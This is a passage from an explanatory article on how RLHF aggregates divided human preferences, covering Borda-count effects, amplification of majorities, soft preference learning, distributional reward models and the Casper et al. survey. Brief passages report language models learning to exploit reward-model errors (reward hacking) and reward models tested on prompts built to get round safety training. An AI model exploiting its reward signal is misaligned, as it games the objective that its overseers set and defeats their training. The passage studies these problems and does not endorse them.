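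A developer could instead train a model to predict the vote share for each pair, then apply a voting rule other than the Borda count. The Copeland rule, for example, counts each answer's majority wins minus its majority losses, and would put A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise vote shares are enough to apply this rule, so it needs no new kind of data. However, it scores an answer only relative to a set of other answers, which makes it more awkward to use in reinforcement learning.

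### An incentive to vote dishonestly

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the example, A's supporters could do this without lying about A. If just over a third of them chose C whenever they saw B and C together, B's sum would fall below 1.2 and A would come first.

Voting theorists have long known of this weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that it gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences, but they do not describe any annotators doing so. Paid contractors probably have little reason to try, since they usually don't see how others vote. The risk seems greater when a company trains on feedback from the public, because an organised group could agree on how to vote.

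### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which option A is always worth 1, while evaluators see option B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average.

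The college chatbot has the same problem, since its users' 80–20 vote against the Pell Grant doesn't reflect how much the 20% need it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show why by rewriting the Borda count as an average of percentiles:

$$BC(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[F_z(u(a,z))\right]$$

As before, u(a,z) is the value of answer a when the hidden context is z, for example when a particular person is judging. F_z turns that value into a percentile among all the answers, with ties counting half. A person's favourite answer gets the same percentile whether its value to them is 3 or 300.

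Even when majorities prefer the answer with the higher average value in every pair, the final ranking can differ from the ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three answers:

| Answer | Value to different people | Average value | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 1.2 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.5 |

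The 10% who value B at 1 are among those who value A at 0. A has the highest average and beats both rivals 60–40, but B ranks first because it beats C so consistently.

Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences has some merit. A rule that maximised average value would give the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Using a percentile instead limits any one person's influence.

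They also prove that ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average value if the variation around each answer's average is independent, has the same distribution for every answer, and meets a mild condition that the normal distribution satisfies. Random errors of equal size would meet these conditions. The ranking can go wrong when some answers divide people more than others, as the grant does.

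### Training turns a majority into near-unanimity

So far this concerns only the scores. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the differences between them. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the effect directly in terms of vote shares. If a share p of people prefer answer A to the only alternative, the trained model's best policy gives A with a probability

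$$\pi(A)\propto \pi_0(A)\,p^{1/\tau}$$

π₀(A) is the probability that the model gave A before this training, and τ is the weight of the drift penalty. The same formula applies to B with 1 − p in place of p. The reward model's gap is the log-odds of the vote, so the earlier multiplier exp(gap/τ) equals the vote's odds to the power 1/τ.

For a 60–40 split and a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58, which produces the 98% in the earlier bakery example. The table shows other splits and penalty weights, also for a model that began with equal odds.

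| Share of people who prefer A | Share of outputs at τ = 1 | Share of outputs at τ = 0.1 | Share of outputs at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues say τ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If the college chatbot began with equal odds and trained at τ = 0.1 on its 80–20 split, it would mention the Pell Grant in about one answer in a million.

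Amplification also makes scarce data more dangerous. If 510 of 1,000 people choose A, there is about a one in four chance that most of the population prefers B. At τ = 0.01, the trained model would still give A 98% of the time.

The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave A only 1% of the time, the 58-fold increase in the odds would raise that to about 37%. The formula describes the best possible policy under the training objective, which actual training may not reach.

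With more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, so p becomes the share of people who rank an answer first. The bakery example with three answers breaks this assumption. In it, 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank B first, so the formula would give A about 98% of the time at τ = 0.1. But the reward model fitted to those votes scores B 0.30 higher than A, so training on its scores would amplify B, the Borda winner, instead of the majority's favourite, and produce B about 95% of the time.

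Whether amplification does harm depends on why people disagreed. It helps when the disagreement comes from mistakes, because it corrects them. When people want different answers, the smaller group rarely gets the one it wants. Amplification also reduces variety when people are indifferent. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people like two synonyms about equally, but the trained model uses one of them nearly all the time.

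### Separating variety from loyalty to the starting model

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the drift penalty, which does two jobs with one weight. It rewards variety in the model's answers, and it penalises answers that the starting model would rarely give. Their remedy, soft preference learning, gives each job its own weight. The model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\alpha H(\pi)-\tau H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

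H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when they are more varied. H(π,π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the starting model would find them unlikely. For two answers, the best policy becomes

$$\pi(A)\propto\pi_0(A)^{\tau/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to τ gives ordinary RLHF. If τ is 0.1, the starting odds are equal and A wins the vote 60–40, A's share is 98% under ordinary RLHF, 88% with α = 0.2, and 60% with α = 1, the same as its share of the vote.

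Giving each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it isn't obviously fairer to individual users. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and each user gets one answer without being able to state a preference, always giving A pleases 60% of them. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

The case for variety is stronger when the answers shape public opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. A widely used chatbot that almost always named the first policy would make the other three less visible than they are among the public.

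To test the method, the researchers trained separate versions of the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimization and with soft preference learning. Each version wrote 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The researchers then compared three measures of quality with three measures of variety, for nine combinations.

The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each next word more random. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of code. Soft preference learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so the most likely answer stays the most likely. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat three sampling methods more refined than temperature in six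 of them.

Variety helped with difficult mathematics too. The researchers counted how often at least one of 128 attempts was correct on the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Soft preference learning did 10% better than standard training and 4% better than standard training with a raised temperature. On easy and medium problems, standard training did best. On multiple-choice questions, soft preference learning made the models less overconfident with little change in accuracy.

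Quality fell as α increased, so the best results came from values between the standard setting and the one that matches the vote. Slocum and colleagues suggest label noise as a reason. Annotators disagreed on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and if much of that disagreement was random error, some amplification helps by removing the error. The main experiments measured how varied the answers were, which is easier than checking whether the mix of answers matches the mix of opinions in a population.

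Soft preference learning also leaves the reward model unchanged. In the bakery example with three answers, if all three start out equally likely and α = 1, the method would produce B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. But B was the first choice 40% of the time, A 60% and C 0%. Matching a population's preferences therefore requires a reward model that represents them correctly.

### Replacing the score with a distribution

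A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, so it can predict the same average for two answers but a wider spread for the one people disagree about. None of the models below receives the annotator's identity, so their spread can't separate lasting differences between people from occasional mistakes.

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, comes in two versions. The mean-and-variance version fits a normal distribution to each answer. The categorical version gives each answer a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. To predict a vote, it draws one value for each answer, and the higher value wins. For a vote for A, the loss is

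$$-\log\sum_{i}\sum_{j}P_A(v_i)\,P_B(v_j)\,W(v_i,v_j)$$

P_A(v_i) is the probability that A has the value v_i. W is 1 if A's value is higher, 0 if it is lower, and one half if the two values are equal. Training adjusts the two distributions so that the predicted votes match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

A distribution still can't show how much people care. In the example from Casper and colleagues, a categorical model could fix A's value at one level and give B a 40% chance of a higher value. The model predicts the same votes whether that value is slightly or much higher, so the comparison doesn't determine B's average.

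To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues define

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+E[\sigma^2]}$$

μ is the mean of an answer's distribution and σ² is its variance, with the variance and the average taken over all answers. If every answer had a single definite score, r² would be 1. It falls as the spread within answers grows relative to the differences between them.

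They first tested the method on artificial data in which each answer was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the answer's value was always a. From 0.8 upwards, it was 2a or 0 with equal probability, so its average was still a. The standard model's scores closely followed the Borda count. The answer at 1 has the highest average value, but by the percentile formula its Borda count is the same as that of the answer at 0.45. The distributional models correctly showed a wide spread for answers above 0.8.

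The second test used HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. In the original data, the prompts gave away which standard applied, because people had written most of the harmlessness prompts to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. These are the r² values:

| Training data | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
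|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the standards lowered r² in both versions, as it should. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from a single standard in the other, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same kind of model.

The researchers also used the spread to make the reward model more cautious, scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution. This penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. On prompts designed to get round safety training, the standard model scored the unsafe answer higher in 25% of pairs, and the cautious categorical model did so in 13%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. The categorical model scored the unsafe answer higher in 32% of pairs when the researchers used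 its average scores, so the improvement came from using the low-end scores.

This is good evidence that the method can detect two conflicting standards when researchers mix them in equal parts, but much weaker evidence about diversity between people, because the experiment didn't vary who was judging and an AI model supplied half of the labels. The spread also isn't designed to measure uncertainty from too little data. The network can extrapolate a narrow distribution for an answer unlike anything in the training data.

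### Using ties and strong votes

When distributional preference learning compares two answers, it draws their values independently, even though the same person judges both. Suppose two equally large camps value a blunt answer at 2 and −2, and a small edit raises these values to 2.1 and −1.9. Everyone prefers the edited version, but independent draws predict that it wins only 75% of the time, because a quarter of them compare the second camp's −1.9 for the edited version with the first camp's 2 for the original. The model can fit the unanimous preference only by understating how much the camps disagree.

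Zhang and colleagues, who studied the contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, changed the mean-and-variance model to allow for this. The variance of the difference between two answers becomes

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation ρ is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie. The model also predicts how strong each vote is. It predicts a tie if the pair's values differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more than 1.5.

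These thresholds let the model learn about the spread from evenly split pairs, which it can't do when the votes are simple choices. If two answers have equal means and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of the votes should be ties and almost none should be significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 3, only 13% should be ties, and 31% should be significant preferences on each side.

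The researchers trained the Bradley-Terry model shown here on majority labels and the other models on every annotator's label. They measured how often each model correctly predicted an annotator's choice, and how well it distinguished pairs that annotators strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. On the second measure, 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: spotting contested pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: spotting contested pairs |
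|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, independent draws | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Adding ties and preference strength made the mean-and-variance model as accurate as Bradley-Terry and better at detecting contested pairs. The version with independent draws did badly, which is surprising because Siththaranjan and colleagues found it about as accurate as a standard model on HH-RLHF. Its poor performance may therefore depend on the dataset or the training settings.

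The improved model's spread is closer to a measure of diversity because near-indifference should now appear as ties rather than disagreement. Careless votes and overlooked errors still widen it. A score of about 0.6 is too low to classify individual pairs reliably, though it could help a developer choose which ones to ask more people about.

### Learning the spread from ratings

Dorka uses ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each quality, his model predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. If 40% of people rate an answer 1 and 60% rate it 5, the 30% quantile is 1 and the 70% quantile is 5. A model that predicts only the average gives 3.4, a rating nobody chose.

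A second network then combines the qualities by taking a weighted average of their quantiles, with weights that depend on the prompt. This can make raters appear to disagree about an answer's overall score when they actually agree. Suppose half the raters give an answer 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every rater's overall score is 3. But the low quantiles of both qualities are 1 and the high quantiles are 5, so the combined distribution puts half the raters at 1 and half at 5.

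Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model, Llama-3 8B. ArmoRM, also built on Llama-3 8B, has a similar design but predicts a single score for each quality. It reached 90.8, so most of the difference probably doesn't come from predicting a distribution. RewardBench counts one answer in each pair as correct, so it can't show whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement.

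### Why a mean and a spread need anchors

Fang and colleagues point out that votes alone can't determine the mean and spread of an answer's score. The mean-and-variance model predicts each vote from the difference between the two answers' means, divided by their combined spread. So doubling every mean and every spread doesn't change any prediction, and neither does adding 100 to every mean.

A developer could settle both by convention, for example by setting the average score to 0 and the average spread to 1. The harder practical problem is that many prompts have only one pair of answers, and a developer can't separate the difference in means from the spread using a single vote share.

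Fang and colleagues therefore add two coarse labels for each answer, which they call anchors. The labels record whether the answer's value is above a low threshold t₁ and whether it is above a higher threshold t₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ the corresponding points on the standard normal curve. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=t_1+\sigma z_1$$

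Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of judgements of an answer pass the lower one while 16% pass the higher one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is about −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If 69% pass the lower threshold and 31% pass the higher one, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations, which can be solved for the mean and the spread.

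The researchers trained models on four datasets with split votes, labeling each answer with the share of annotators who chose it. They created the anchors with an existing Skywork reward model or with DeepSeek language models as judges. These are the accuracies for two of the datasets, with Llama-3.2-3B as the underlying model and anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

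| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, two anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The anchors improved accuracy considerably on RewardBench but only slightly on PPE-P. When trained on MultiPref, the anchored model did worse on PPE-P than a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Without anchors, the spread did not consistently improve accuracy and was strongly correlated with the mean. The anchors weakened that correlation. With half of the anchor labels, the model still outperformed nearly all the alternatives on RewardBench.

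Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a small language model and evaluated its answers with a separate reward model. Performance remained stable with the anchored models. It soon deteriorated with the unanchored mean-and-variance model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, as the language model learned to exploit errors in their scores.

These gains may come from the anchors, which add the judgement of strong outside models, rather than from a better estimate of disagreement. None of the alternatives in the comparison received that information. A fairer comparison would give the same labels to a Bradley-Terry model. The final judge also gave each answer one score, so the test measured general quality rather than how well the answers suited people with different tastes.

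The source of the anchors also affects what the spread means. The equations assume that the coarse labels vary in the same way as people's judgements. But an existing reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its labels contain no variation between people. The new model's uncertainty about which side of a threshold an answer falls on mostly reflects how hard it is to predict the existing model's score, and more training data could reduce it. The vote shares add information about human disagreement, so the resulting spread combines that disagreement with this reducible uncertainty. Having several people grade each answer against the two thresholds would make the spread a better measure of how much their judgements vary.

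## Why the 2023 survey of RLHF problems stresses both

The survey by Casper and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, catalogues what can go wrong at each step of RLHF. Its 32 authors worked mostly at universities such as MIT, Harvard and UC Berkeley. Three of them, Siththaranjan, Slocum and Hadfield-Menell, later co-wrote the papers on hidden context and soft preference learning.

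The survey stresses both scarce data and diverse preferences because solving one problem doesn't solve the other. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove disagreement, and a reward model that represents every group still needs enough comparisons from each. This explanation follows from the survey's list of problems, but Casper and colleagues don't state it explicitly.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

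The survey lists 23 problems. Casper and colleagues call 13 of them tractable, meaning that developers could deal with them by doing RLHF better. The other ten are fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Developers can reduce a fundamental problem, but they need other safety measures for what remains. (Two sentences in the survey state that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". A "not" is almost certainly missing, because the closing discussion states the opposite.)

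An appendix gives a reason for each label. These are the entries closest to scarcity and diversity:

| Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better feedback costs more | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort to collect |
| Reward models generalise badly even from correct labels | Fundamental, but marginal | A finite sample can't fully represent endless possible cases |
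| The language model drifts to answers that the reward model scores badly | Tractable | Better training methods can help |
| Evaluators don't represent the public | Tractable | Developers can select and train evaluators better |
| One person's values are hard to express as a reward | Fundamental, but marginal | Nobody can model a person's context perfectly |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | "Trivial", and a limit of AI alignment itself |

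Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft. They class annotators' mistakes as tractable although nobody can eliminate them, and poor generalisation as fundamental although better sampling reduces it.

The definition of "fundamental" also fits scarcity and diversity poorly. A developer who gave up RLHF would still have both problems, because learning from people by any method means paying for their time, and conflicting preferences would be a problem for any AI system meant to serve everyone. For these two, "fundamental" is better read as "impossible to remove completely" than as "solvable by some other method".

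### Scarce data

Developers with limited budgets must choose which preference data to collect. If an annotator can judge thirty short exchanges or three long conversations in an hour, a developer who wants many labels will collect few on long conversations. Casper and colleagues expect this to make RLHF less effective for long conversations.

Developers can get more from each label through active learning, which means asking people about the comparisons that the reward model is least sure of. This requires a good measure of the model's confidence, and Casper and colleagues warn that the usual deep learning heuristics can be unreliable. If a reward model is wrongly confident about legal letters, for example, the developer would never ask people about them. Companies are also tempted to save money by using free data from their products' users, which may be biased or even include deliberate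 sabotage.

When reinforcement learning moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the preference data, developers usually collect new comparisons after some amount of training. Doing this too often wastes information in the labels they already have, but if they wait too long, the language model starts producing answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Fresh comparisons also have a weakness, since they usually involve answers that the current language model wrote. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, and those it underrates disappear. In the bakery case, a reward model that underrates gentle answers early on would train the language model to stop writing them. Later annotators would then never see a gentle answer to choose, so the new data would lack the choices that could have corrected this early mistake about a minority's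 taste.

### A corrected model of feedback

Casper and colleagues first describe feedback with the formula that researchers commonly use:

$$x_i\sim\pi,\qquad y_i=f(H,x_i,\epsilon_i)$$

Here π is the language model, x is an example of its output, H is the human who judges it, ε is random noise and y is the feedback. The formula includes only one human, so if several people gave the feedback, their differences can only appear as noise.

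Another appendix to the survey replaces this with a fuller version:

$$H_j^{s},H_j^{f}\sim\Delta H,\qquad x_i\sim s(\pi,H_j^{s},c_i^{s}),\qquad y_i=f\left(v(\pi,x_i),H_j^{f},c_i^{f}\right)$$

ΔH is a population of people. One person drawn from it, Hˢ, helps produce the example, for instance by writing the prompt, and another, Hᶠ, judges it. Each acts in a context c, such as a mood or a deadline. The function v determines what the judge sees, which may be only part of the situation.

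In the bakery example, one person asks for advice, and a judge at the end of a long shift reads only the text on the screen and picks the blunt answer. The first formula uses the text and the choice, and assumes the same person made every choice. The second separates the judge's taste from the effect of the long shift.

The formula no longer has a noise term, so the context has to account for a careless click and the person for a sincere minority vote, much as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' account of hidden context. But the formula helps a developer only if the dataset records who judged each answer and under what conditions. It also doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so it corrects the treatment of diversity but does not address scarcity.

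### The argument from diversity

Casper and colleagues' case against a single reward function runs as follows:

1. People differ in their preferences, expertise and capabilities.
2. One reward function cannot express these differences.
3. Fitting one to everybody's votes is therefore a mistake in the model. It treats the differences as noise, so the majority wins and under-represented groups may lose out.

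People clearly differ, but the survey's evidence for this is thin. It cites agreement rates between annotators and a 2018 robotics paper by Biyik and Sadigh that found distinct clusters of feedback. But annotators also disagree when they make mistakes or have almost no preference. MultiPref later provided better evidence by finding pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Differences in expertise don't support the argument in the same way. If a pharmacist notices a dangerous dose that others miss, the developer should trust the pharmacist rather than build a second reward function for everyone else.

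The claim about a single function is true if the function receives only the prompt and the answer, because it can't score the blunt bakery answer both above and below the gentle one. If people agreed on which answer was better and differed only in how much they cared, one function could still rank the answers correctly for everyone.

Whether fitting one reward function is a mistake depends on its purpose. A score gap of 0.41 describes neither camp's preferences, but it correctly predicts that 60% of people will choose A. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer needs some summary of the votes, but standard training supplies one without the developer choosing it. That summary also differs somewhat from majority rule when there are three or more answers, because the scores then follow average win rates.

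The survey overstates one of the results it cites to support its case. Casper and colleagues say Zhao and colleagues proved that binary preferences can't identify a mixture of reward functions without further context. In principle, though, pairwise votes on five or more answers can usually identify two groups.

### What a minority loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the argument into a theorem. Write φ̂ for the parameters that a reward model learns from the available votes, φ* for those it would learn from unlimited votes by everyone, and φᵤ for those it would learn from unlimited votes by group u alone. The error for that group has two parts:

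$$\hat\phi-\phi_u=(\hat\phi-\phi^*)+(\phi^*-\phi_u)$$

The first bracket is the error from scarce data, which more votes reduce. The second is the error from diversity, which remains however many votes the developer collects. Chakraborty and colleagues assume unlimited data, so that the first bracket is zero, and prove a minimum size for the second:

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

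Here ηᵤ is the group's share of the votes and D is an upper limit on the length of the embeddings. With two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the groups' vote shares.

Suppose 80% of people belong to a group that chooses the blunt answer 80% of the time, and the rest choose it 20% of the time. Then ε is 0.6. With D = 1, the error is at least 0.12 for the minority and 0.03 for the majority. If the embeddings of the two answers are 1 and −1, the actual errors are about 1.07 and 0.32, so the theorem shows that the minority's error can't be zero, but its lower bound is far below the actual error. The proof also assumes that a single reward function can reproduce the pooled votes exactly, which isn't always possible, as the bakery example with three answers showed.

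Chakraborty and colleagues then trained single reward models on data from two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. The last column gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
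| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Yet a developer who tested it on a random sample of users would measure 69% accuracy, the same as when the groups are equal in size, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so the experiment shows what happens when two groups differ this much, but not how often real groups do.

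### Giving the reward model the user as an input

One reply to the survey is that developers could use a personalised reward model, which also takes information about the user as an input. They would still collect feedback, fit a reward model and use it to train a language model, which is how Casper and colleagues define RLHF. So RLHF, under this definition, can represent differences between people if developers have enough data on each person.

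Casper and colleagues expect algorithms that model several evaluators or adapt to individuals to help, but they argue that none of these can align one AI system with groups whose views conflict. This limitation matters little in the bakery case, where each user can get the advice they like without affecting anyone else, but it matters when people have to share an outcome. For example, if some citizens want a public chatbot to answer questions about a disputed drug and others want it to refuse, the developer can know each person's view and still not know which policy to adopt.

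The survey's heading therefore covers two claims. The first is that a single function of prompt and answer can't express conflicting preferences, though an extra input fixes that. The second is that no system can fully satisfy people who want incompatible things from it. Only the second claim justifies calling the problem a limit of alignment itself.

Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that, even with a correct reward function for every group, a developer who trains one model has to choose how to combine them. They propose maximising the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose one policy gives 80% of users a reward of 10 and the others a reward of 2, while another gives everyone 3. The first has the higher average, at 8.4, but their rule picks the second. More preference data can make these numbers more accurate but can't determine which rule is fair. Casper and colleagues compare the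 problem to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be more acceptable than the alternatives. They recommend studying RLHF as a voting system.

### No direct comparison of the two sources

Casper and colleagues discuss scarcity and diversity separately. They cover the cost of feedback under data quality, unfamiliar answers under reward generalisation and joint training, and diversity under misspecified models. One sentence on comparisons mentions both randomness in a person's feedback and differences between evaluators as examples of why a learned ranking may be wrong, but it doesn't separate their effects.

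The 2023 survey comes closest to distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty in a passage on mode collapse, the loss of variety that reinforcement learning causes. A model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes should always answer "probably" rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. For other matters, such as gender balance, people want the outputs to vary. The passage separates doubt about a fact from variety that people want, but it concerns a model's answers and not the preference data behind them.

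Later papers have cited the survey fairly, but each for only one of the two sources of uncertainty it covers. *RewardUQ* cites it for the expense of good preference data and the flaws of reward models trained on limited, noisy datasets, and then addresses only epistemic uncertainty. Chakraborty and colleagues cite it for the neglect of diversity, and then assume unlimited data.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts from the survey's list and questions assumptions behind it. Reinforcement learning grew out of control problems with a clear measure of success, such as using the least energy. But preferences drift over time, and a minority of economists think they are prohibitively difficult to measure, partly because people also have preferences about their own and each other's preferences. If those economists are right,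 a separate reward function for each person wouldn't be enough either. Gilbert also co-wrote the survey, so the paper extends the survey's argument but doesn't independently confirm it.

### Recommendations

For scarce data, Casper and colleagues recommend tracking uncertainty about the reward instead of trusting one score. A developer can train an ensemble of reward models, steer the language model away from situations that the reward model hasn't seen, or switch to a safe fallback policy. For diversity, they suggest reward models that allow for several reward functions, so that training doesn't treat minority preferences as noise and suppress them.

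The survey lists these suggestions together, with no advice on when to use which. A developer who used only the ensemble could mistake agreement among its models for agreement among users.

Casper and colleagues also want companies that use RLHF in high-stakes applications to disclose details to the public or to auditors. The most relevant are:

- how they selected and trained the evaluators
- how they chose the examples for comparison
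- what type of feedback they collected
- how consistent the evaluators were with one another
- which loss function they used, and how it modelled disagreement, for example as noise.

An auditor would learn from the last item whether the company had considered diversity. To separate carelessness from lasting differences, the auditor would also need to know how often evaluators give the same answer when asked the same question again, which isn't on the survey's list.

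### How the claims look in 2026

In their 2026 statistical review, Liu, Shi and Sun don't cite the 2023 survey but identify similar problems. They ask whose preferences a reward model represents, how reliable its estimates are, how to collect feedback efficiently, and what happens to its errors when a language model optimises against it. The two papers draw on some of the same research, so their agreement is not fully independent.

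Human feedback is still expensive, but training on mathematics and code now requires less of it. Liu, Shi and Sun report that AI judges can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. Casper and colleagues had earlier been cautious about AI feedback because people disagreed with it in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases in three sets of experiments. Liu, Shi and Sun share the concern that a judge's bias can distort training.

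Later evidence supports the warning about confidence measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested whether existing methods could pick out the answers that a reward model scores accurately. Ensembles, dropout and other methods generally did better than choosing answers at random, but their performance varied between datasets and measures. The paper's own method did best throughout, but this result needs independent confirmation.

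Liu, Shi and Sun also support the survey's warning about unfamiliar answers, and explain why a reward model's accuracy on existing comparisons offers little protection. Suppose a hundred answers are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The answer with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. The errors may be even larger when a language model produces answers unlike those in the preference data.

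The claim that current techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise was fair in 2023 but is now too broad. Liu, Shi and Sun describe several personalised reward models. However, the standard formula still assumes that evaluators share the same preferences, and some of the alternatives allow evaluators to differ only in reliability.

Researchers have followed the advice to track uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* lists at least six papers that penalise uncertain rewards. Even so, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that preference-based methods typically ignore uncertainty once the reward model is trained. It proposes reducing the reward wherever human annotations vary. In the bakery example, this rule would discourage both the blunt and the gentle answer if people disagreed about how to rate each one, even if every rating was careful and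 sincere.

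## Learning what individuals and groups want from short histories

When people's preferences differ, a developer has less data for learning what each person wants. The developer could use every comparison if everyone wanted the same thing, but otherwise has to divide the data among people, which leaves only a short preference history for each.

Suppose a preference history has 10,000 comparisons between blunt and gentle answers. The standard error of a vote share is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives:

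| Whose preference | Comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| A group that cast 2% of the votes | 200 | 0.035 |
| One person's | 8 | 0.18 |

The developer could avoid the larger errors by using the pooled rate for everybody, but this would introduce an error that more data does not reduce. If 70% of all votes favour blunt answers and the small group chooses them only 30% of the time, the pooled rate is wrong about the group by 40 percentage points, even with a million comparisons. The group's own 200 votes give a much better estimate.

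For people closer to the average, pooling often works better. Let p be a person's true rate of choosing blunt answers and m the pooled rate. The person's own n votes have a smaller expected squared error than the pooled rate when

$$n>\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-m)^2}$$

With m = 0.7, someone whose true rate is 0.3 needs two votes, but someone whose true rate is 0.6 needs more than 24. The developer can't use this rule directly because it depends on p, the number they are trying to find.

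### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise that uses a weighted average of a person's own rate and the pooled rate:

$$\hat p=w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+k},\qquad k=\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

Here ȳ is the share of the person's n votes that went to blunt answers. The constant k is the variation within people divided by the variation between them. The more people differ from one another, the smaller k is, and the more weight the estimate gives to a person's few votes relative to the pool's average.

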